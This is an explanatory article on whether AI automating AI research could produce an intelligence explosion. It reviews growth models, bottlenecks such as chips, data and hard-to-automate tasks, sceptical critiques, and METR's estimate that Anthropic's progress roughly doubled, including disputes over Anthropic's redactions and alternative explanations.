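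Davidson and Houlden admit that this involves a lot of guesswork. The 700-fold improvement for GPT-2 since 2019 is less than three orders of magnitude. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

The other obstacle is the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In each round, researchers, human or artificial, have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. If a round always takes at least a week, only about a hundred can fit into 23 months. Each round could bring a bigger improvement than the last, but a hundred finite improvements still add up to a finite one, so a singularity would require the generation time to shrink towards zero.

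Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. In the standard equation, with β at 0.4, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 15 percent. If each doubling instead raised it by a fixed amount, equal to the initial growth rate, the doublings would take about 3 months, 1.5 months, 1 month, 0.75 months and so on. These intervals also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the software never becomes infinitely good.

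The first ten doublings would still take only about nine months, compared with 17 months in the case that leads to a singularity. For safety, the amount and speed of progress before the acceleration stops therefore matter much more than whether an equation has a singularity.

### Estimating the returns to software research

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate the ratio from the period when people did the work. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each doubling of effort speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ, and each doubling of software quality slows it by a factor of 2^β. If software doubled 1.5 times for every doubling of effort, λ must be 1.5 times β. Researchers can therefore calculate the ratio from past growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

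Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) describes this as the conventional way to infer whether the loop will explode, but it is open to a serious objection. The historical figures come from years in which research staffs grew two- or threefold, while automation could multiply the workforce by hundreds almost at once. Much of the extra labour might be wasted if the work can't be divided among so many researchers.

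In early 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson used estimates of this kind to argue that a software intelligence explosion was plausible. Davidson and Houlden then tried to estimate its size. According to their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the best data came from Epoch AI's study of computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They lowered this to 1.2 after adjusting for the chips that experiments need and for AI getting smarter as well as cheaper to run.

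Their range for the ratio runs from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. They give equal probability to equal percentage increases within that range, which implies about a 60 percent chance that the ratio is above 1 and progress accelerates. That figure depends mostly on their judgement of how wide the range should be.

The median settings also imply much gentler acceleration than a ratio above 1 might suggest. Each doubling of software takes only about 3 percent less time than the last, compared with about 30 percent in *AI 2027*. Davidson and Houlden also lower the ratio a little after every doubling, so it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. With their median settings, progress speeds up at first, then begins to slow after training becomes a few factors of ten more efficient.

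Much of the rapid progress that Davidson and Houlden forecast therefore comes from the initial jump. They imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labour grows 900-fold. Surveys of AI researchers suggested this would make software progress 10 to 28 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made many of the easier improvements. Their estimate of the returns to adding labour gives a similar figure. Their median exponent, which accounts for the need for experiments, is 0.3, and 900 to the power of 0.3 is 7.7.

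Davidson and Houlden then ran many simulations with chips held fixed. These gave about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen within one year, and about a 40 percent chance that it would happen within four months. The chance of ten years of progress in one year was about 20 percent. Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and in this scenario it would start from systems that already matched human researchers. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

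S measures how much work a given stock of chips can do. Davidson and Houlden convert gains in intelligence into an equivalent number of extra copies, but Ord objects that models that count only efficiency describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards these models as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers would presumably work on making their successors smarter as well as more efficient.

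### How the feedback splits into links

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback while people are still doing much of the research. They break the feedback into three links. The first is the returns to research, the same ratio as before, which measures how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. The second is how much models improve when algorithms improve, and the third is how much research effort grows when models improve. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three, and progress accelerates without outside help if that product exceeds 1.

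To estimate the returns to research, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which gives a ratio of 1. They measure improvement in models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A 2.7-fold increase in training compute has come with a gain of about 6.5 points on this index, and they assume that better algorithms help as much as an equivalent increase in compute.

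The third link, the effect of better models on research effort, is the one they know least about. AI companies publish surveys of how productive their engineers feel, but these don't measure how much more research a company gets done with a slightly better model. Since the other two links multiply to 6.5, the product of all three exceeds 1 if one extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

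The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 percent per point.

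This link can also be estimated indirectly, from the share of a company's research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If the company spends efficiently, a 1 percent increase in AI labour raises total research effort by about 1 percent multiplied by that share. Older data suggest that one extra point on the index is equivalent to running roughly 15 to 35 percent more copies of the model. At 35 percent, the company would reach the threshold once running AI took up about half of its research budget, while at 15 percent even the whole budget would barely be enough. No company publishes this share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

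The comparison between 9 and 15 percent is uncertain because the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent gain would be 19 percent per point, which is above the 15 percent threshold.

The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms have been improving tenfold each year rather than threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they calculated. They also cite a study that found slower progress in the main phase of training, 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, which would raise the threshold to about 18 percent. In a note for METR, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and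 say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Passing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration either. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the compute used by that process, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where people can easily check whether a change worked.

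METR saw some evidence of this pattern when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. An acceleration could also stay confined to tasks like programming and mathematics, because AI only has to be good at improving AI to sustain the loop.

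### Adding chips and money

Holding chips fixed simplifies the calculation, but companies with better AI earn more and spend much of the money on chips and data. Better AI can also improve chip design.

In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the economy as a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in others more productive. They distinguish this technological feedback between sectors from economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive (faster than exponential) if the two together overcome diminishing returns.

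Cunningham and colleagues apply this result to a single AI company or a whole economy. In their version, the strengths of the different loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. That could happen even if the software loop's strength were well below 1. If it were 0.7, for example, the loops that run through revenue, chips and data would have to add more than 0.3.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors automated, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as AI took over further tasks fast enough.

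By six years, growth in the model has become so extreme that something the model leaves out must intervene, so the figure is not a forecast of when anything will become infinite. The simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated, which had not happened by late 2026. Still, notably little automation in other sectors was enough to produce this growth. If the software loop is close to the threshold, as the central estimates suggest, a modest contribution from other sectors could push the total over it.

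These economic loops would probably produce a slower takeoff than the software loop, because a company has to sell its products, raise money and build data centres before it benefits. Because of the economic loops, evidence against a software intelligence explosion is not evidence against every kind of intelligence explosion.

### A loop that runs through several developers

The feedback can also run between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop with a "reproduction number". In an epidemic, this is the average number of people each infected person infects. Here it is the size of each improvement relative to the one that led to it. Gains grow from round to round if the number is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

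Burtsev calculates the number by comparing how strongly better AI raises research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. Only gains that survive testing, training and deployment count, because an idea that never gets into the next model can't help that model do better research.

In the basic version of the model, more money or researchers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company could therefore be advancing very quickly while its loop is still too weak to sustain itself, or have a self-sustaining loop that nobody has noticed yet. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast gains can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however much the company spends.

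A feedback loop can speed up AI progress considerably even if it never sustains itself. Burtsev assumes that without feedback, human-level AI would arrive in 2050 and superintelligence 72 years later. Adding feedback that always stays below the self-sustaining threshold cuts that gap to 53 years, and the strongest feedback he tries cuts it to less than six months. The dates mean little, since he chose the settings to illustrate different possibilities.

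Suppose there are two developers. An improvement worth 10 units at either one leads to another worth 7 units there and one worth 4 units at its rival, which reads the paper, copies the method or hires someone who worked on it. Without sharing, the gains at each company would fade from 10 to 7 to 4.9. With sharing, the combined gains would grow from 10 to 11 to 12.1 and keep growing, so the two companies together would sustain a loop that neither could sustain alone.

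Burtsev simulates three versions of the industry. When laboratories keep most improvements to themselves, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes about six years. In an open industry where no developer could sustain the self-improvement loop alone, it takes less than three years, even though each developer puts in 20 percent less effort. When rival blocs of countries compete, they put in 20 percent more effort but exchange ideas more slowly. Human-level AI then arrives earliest of the three, but superintelligence takes about another four and a half years.

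These comparisons don't isolate the effect of sharing, because Burtsev also varies the effort, the delays and the strength of each developer's own loop. The two-company example is more convincing because it assumes only that improvements spread, which they clearly do through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. A developer could correctly find that its own loop was too weak to sustain itself and still be contributing to an acceleration across the industry.

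## What could slow the acceleration without anyone choosing to?

Automated AI research would still need chips, data and time, none of which can increase as fast as the number of automated researchers. The self-improvement loop may be close to the strength it needs to sustain itself, so a shortage of any of these could decide whether progress keeps accelerating. In their note for METR (2026), two of the economics paper's co-authors review the possible bottlenecks and don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

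### Too few chips for experiments

AI researchers use most of their chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest went into experiments. If the number of researchers grew a hundredfold and the number of chips didn't, most of the new researchers would have to wait for chips.

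How much this would matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips, which measures how easily a company can make up for a shortage of one by using more of the other. Suppose a company starts with a research effort of 1, where researchers and chips are equally important, and then adds researchers but no chips.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
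|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

When the elasticity is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort. A software intelligence explosion could then happen only if improvements became easier to find as software got better. If that were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, so Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025).

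Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. If the price of chips halves relative to researchers' pay, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as many chips per researcher, while a company with an elasticity of 0.5 will use only about 1.4 times as many. They collected figures on staff, pay, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers seemed to be a good substitute for chips.

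They then tried a second version that counts large experiments instead of raw compute. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may have to test it at close to the size of the company's best models, which have grown enormously. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

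The two versions disagree because one treats calculations as the input companies were buying, and the other treats near-frontier experiments as the input. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The price of a calculation was falling relative to wages, so this looks like companies replacing researchers with cheaper compute. But the price of a near-frontier experiment was rising faster than wages, because each one needed so many more calculations. If experiments are the input, companies seem to have spent more on them because researchers couldn't replace them.

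Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption forces the number of near-frontier experiments to stay constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but accounting for the size of the training runs changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the estimate were specified correctly.

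Davidson answers the compute objection by arguing that better researchers need fewer chips for each discovery, because they can choose experiments more carefully, learn more from small ones and stop failures early. Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for this. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier training run, they can do a thousand of them with the compute for one such run. But a one-off gain like this doesn't change whether progress keeps accelerating. To change that, AI would have to keep increasing its advantage over people in learning from small experiments.

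The ceiling in the bottom row of the table is also hard to believe. It implies that a million brilliant researchers, given today's chips, couldn't make progress twice as fast as today's staff. An elasticity that describes modest changes in staffing may not apply to a change that large. Davidson and Houlden assume a milder limit from chips in their forecast, where 900 times as much research labour makes progress only about eight times as fast.

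A shortage of chips could also slow progress by limiting the size of training runs, because some algorithms help only in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithms for the main phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the level of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it further adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

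### Work that AI can't do yet

Suppose AI can do 95 percent of the work in a research project, measured by the time people now spend on it, and people must do the rest. If AI does its part ten times as fast as people do now, the whole project goes about seven times as fast. If AI does its part a hundred times as fast, the project goes about 17 times as fast. Even if AI's part took no time, the project could go only 20 times as fast, because the human part would take as long as before. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives taste, creativity and bureaucracy as examples of what the last 5 percent might contain.

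The limit is much tighter when people still do most of the work. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision. If that 26 percent took no time and everything else went at the old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger because AI also helps people with the rest of the work.

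The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that such bottlenecks weaken the feedback as AI workers multiply. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Suppose AI does half the tasks, people do the other half, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. At first, 10 percent more AI workers raise output by nearly 5 percent. Once there are nine times as many as at the start, another 10 percent raise output by less than 1 percent, and at 99 times as many, by less than 0.1 percent. A loop that is strong enough to sustain itself at first could therefore fall below the threshold later.

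Davidson and colleagues agree that these bottlenecks are important, but they show that AI can offset them by taking over new tasks fast enough. In the research project, if AI learns to do half of the remaining 5 percent, the maximum speed-up doubles from 20 to 40. If it then learns half of what remains, the maximum doubles again. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and assumes that plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of the other. More copies of the same AI would then help little, but an AI that could do more kinds of work might help a lot.

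The acceleration therefore depends mainly on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks. Anthropic's figure rose very fast, from 1 percent to 26 percent in five months. But companies presumably automate the easiest work first, and the last few percent, which limit the acceleration, could take much longer. GovAI interprets the preliminary evidence as suggesting that the feedback could overcome both hard-to-automate tasks and diminishing returns.

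In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating just 13 percent of tasks in every sector of the economy is enough for explosive growth, and 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. This doesn't settle whether a bottleneck could slow growth, because the calculation assumes an elasticity of 1 between tasks, which rules out the bottleneck. Even under that assumption, an economy only slightly past the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

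### Training time and data

A new model can't do research until a company has trained it, and a large training run takes months. Ord points out that runaway growth requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero. If every training run took four months, a company could complete only three generations a year, however good its researchers were.

But a company can use better algorithms to finish sooner. With algorithms 16 times as efficient, it could cut a four-month run to one month and still give the new model four times the effective compute of the old one. It would give up some capability in each generation to start the next one earlier. It can also improve an existing model with a shorter round of extra training or with better tools. Training time therefore seems more likely to slow an acceleration than to prevent one.

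Data could be a harder limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Some of it came from filtering the text that models first learn from, which looks like a one-time gain. Much of the rest came from spending heavily on tasks and examples for later training. AI might produce more of those, including the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research finding that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If that is right, data might never become the bottleneck.

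AI can most easily make its own training data where a computer can check the answers. This is true of programming, mathematics and a lot of AI research, since a computer can measure whether a program trains faster. It is less clear how AI would produce good training data for deciding which research direction will matter in two years.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI will become central to building AI, and expects at least a year of rapid progress. But in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he expects the trend to look more like a straight line than an exponential in hindsight. In his account, a runaway loop has to keep going by itself, produce bigger gains each time, and not lose efficiency along the way. He thinks friction undermines all three conditions, and that adding more agents and compute to a problem brings more waste and repetition.

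The growth equation already accounts for part of this, because it allows for duplicated work. It also covers the "complexity brake" that Lambert appeals to, which is Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Subtracting either one from the equation's result would count it twice.

Lambert's more distinctive argument is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. AI agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set. But a model with a better score isn't always more useful to people, or better at designing the next experiment. Lambert says that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers get many ideas to work together,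 which is a different skill from optimising one number.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes Dwarkesh Patel's opposing argument that AI went from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years wherever people could check the answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. Patel thinks AI research can be checked in the same way, and that much of it consists of persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, which AI is already very good at.

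Patel and Lambert could both be right about different parts of the work. Patel's argument is strong when the task is to make training cheaper, where success is easy to measure. Lambert's is stronger when the task is to judge whether a new model is better overall, because no single test measures that. If AI mastered only the measurable part, it could produce the kind of growth spurt that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

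On the Epoch Capabilities Index, gaining the same number of points each year corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. A linear trend on that index would rule out an acceleration, but AI would still be improving very fast.

### Naam's estimate of the gap

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he could be doing the same.

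Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues, who found a much smaller gap than Naam did. With the 9 percent gain per point that they derived from Anthropic engineers' reports, the loop would need to strengthen by a factor of less than 2 to reach their 15 percent threshold. With the smaller gains in METR's survey, it would need to strengthen by a factor of about 4 to 7.

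The same model can also produce a gap the same size as Naam's. One extra point on the index is worth about as much as running 15 to 35 percent more copies of the AI. If running AI accounts for a tenth of research spending, the extra point adds about 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, which is only a tenth to a fifth of the 15 percent required.

The result therefore depends heavily on that unpublished share, which was probably tiny until recently. OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in July, which means that running coding models took up less than 1 percent of its research compute six months earlier.

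Several other assumptions matter:

- Algorithms have been improving threefold a year, rather than tenfold as one estimate has it.
- Each extra point adds the same amount to research productivity as it did in the recent past.
- The supply of chips and data stays fixed, so the calculation leaves out the loops that run through revenue and investment.

Later evidence is mainly about how much AI contributes to research. In November, METR estimated that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests a larger contribution than the earlier surveys did. The estimate also weakens one of Naam's supporting arguments, which Smith summarises as there being no sign that progress was speeding up. But it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because AI could double the pace of research once without each improvement leading to a bigger one.

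Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that supports Naam's view. They agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares the length of task that AI can complete according to benchmarks with the length that OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based figure is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and task length doubled every four months, real work would trail the benchmarks by only about 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts predicted.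 If this continues, forecasts based on benchmarks will put the automation of research too early.

### Capabilities and adoption

Many arguments for slow change are about how quickly people will use AI rather than how quickly it will improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known such argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. They expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people, organisations and laws can adapt, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

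This fits what most companies have seen so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years. Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees with part of the diagnosis, writing in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work.

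Slow adoption elsewhere does little to stop an AI company from using its own models for research. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against a sudden transformation of the economy than against rapid gains in capability.

Adoption affects capabilities because it brings in revenue, which helps pay for chips. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company couldn't buy $1 trillion of compute a year in 2027 on the expectation of tenfold annual growth, because it would go bankrupt if growth were only fivefold. Politics can also restrict the supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

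Wider use also gives developers data and shows them where their models fail, so a company that kept its best AI to itself would lose some of this information. But investors who expect future sales have funded much of the companies' research, more than current revenue has. Slow adoption might therefore do little to hold back the research until investors stopped expecting those sales.

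## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The forecasters who in November 2026 moved their dates to 2027 relied heavily on one estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence for that estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures on code, agent use and completed tasks, but most of these measure how busy their researchers and agents are rather than how fast AI is improving.

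### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

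METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. A statistical method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so Anthropic can score a model that has been run on only some of the benchmarks. To check for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then compare the slopes.

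Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace. This result partly reflects unreleased models, and an earlier estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

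Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of the apparent acceleration a measurement error, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't be surprising.

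METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI's share of the increase is about 0.7, which matches the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated for AI alone. METR thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

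Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had forecast a smaller speed-up for 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

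The redactions matter most for the 80 percent figure. The public can see the index scores and dispute the slope, but Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the increase. They might not settle the question, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

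An earlier case shows how much a company's wording can matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and said that a factor of two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the speed-up was well below two. After reading the private version, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

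Naam, who doubts that automation is as close as the forecasters think, calls the redactions irresponsible. Anthropic has a serious reason for them, since publishing its methods could speed up its rivals. But for now the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important question.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist points out in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that something similar had already happened in 2024, when OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast. Epoch AI dates the change to the first reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. After those models appeared, the best score on the public index rose by 14 points a year up to September 2026, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

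Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024, but in late 2025 they too began rising about twice as fast. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because agents weren't good enough yet. So the later acceleration may only mean that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

This explanation fits the public scores well. It also fits the timing, because Anthropic's scores began rising faster before its engineers were producing much more code. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but that doesn't count against the explanation, since OpenAI's lasted longer. METR accepts that other factors helped at the start but thinks AI is now the main cause, for reasons that Anthropic redacted. Both explanations could be partly right, with better training methods starting the acceleration and AI help becoming more important later.

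The shape of the curve is uncertain too. METR had argued that there was more than a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived. dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. On that reading, some of the apparent acceleration came from a single unusually good generation of models.

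Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but disputes how much of it AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but researchers also need chips for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can use more of these chips, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy them. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's equation, in which research effort equals labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If labour and chips both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the proportional growth in effort. After allowing for the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

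Whether to subtract the chips depends on the question. An estimate of how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI should arguably count them as an effect of AI, because Anthropic would have had less reason to buy them. But they should be subtracted if the question is whether AI could keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

### Cotra's tenfold uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps:

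1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** If AI speeds up only the algorithms and not the growth of training compute, the algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.
2. **From algorithms to labour.** If researchers and experiments are equally important and the number of chips doesn't change, research effort grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
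3. **From the start of the acceleration to now.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the uplift is about tenfold.

A tenfold uplift, in Cotra's sense, is as if everyone at Anthropic could think, read, talk and type ten times as fast, living through ten days for each day that passed outside. This is different from giving each researcher the equivalent of nine more colleagues, and hiring more people probably couldn't have achieved it.

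The reasoning is sound in outline, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table below covers only the first two steps. The lower figure in each range assumes algorithms normally account for two thirds of progress, and the higher figure assumes half.

| Speed-up in overall progress caused by AI | Speed-up needed in algorithms | Research uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.5–3.0 | 6–9 |
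| 1.7 | 2.1–2.4 | 4–6 |
| 1.3 | 1.5–1.6 | 2–3 |

The middle row uses METR's main estimate, with 80 percent of the increase attributed to AI. The bottom row applies the same 80 percent to the estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models. Because the second step squares the number, a modest change in the measured speed-up changes the uplift a lot.

The second step also assumes that extra experiment compute didn't contribute to the speed-up. If Anthropic increased its experiment compute as much as AI increased its researchers' labour, each would need to grow only 2.5- to 3-fold beyond its normal growth to produce the speed-up in the top row. If chips are a tighter bottleneck than Cotra assumes, the uplift would have to be more than 9-fold.

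The third step is the hardest to check because it depends on how long AI has been speeding up research and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially more or less than 10. She notes that 10 is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic staff informally report from internal models. Those reports are weak support, because people are bad at judging how much faster AI makes them.

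### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

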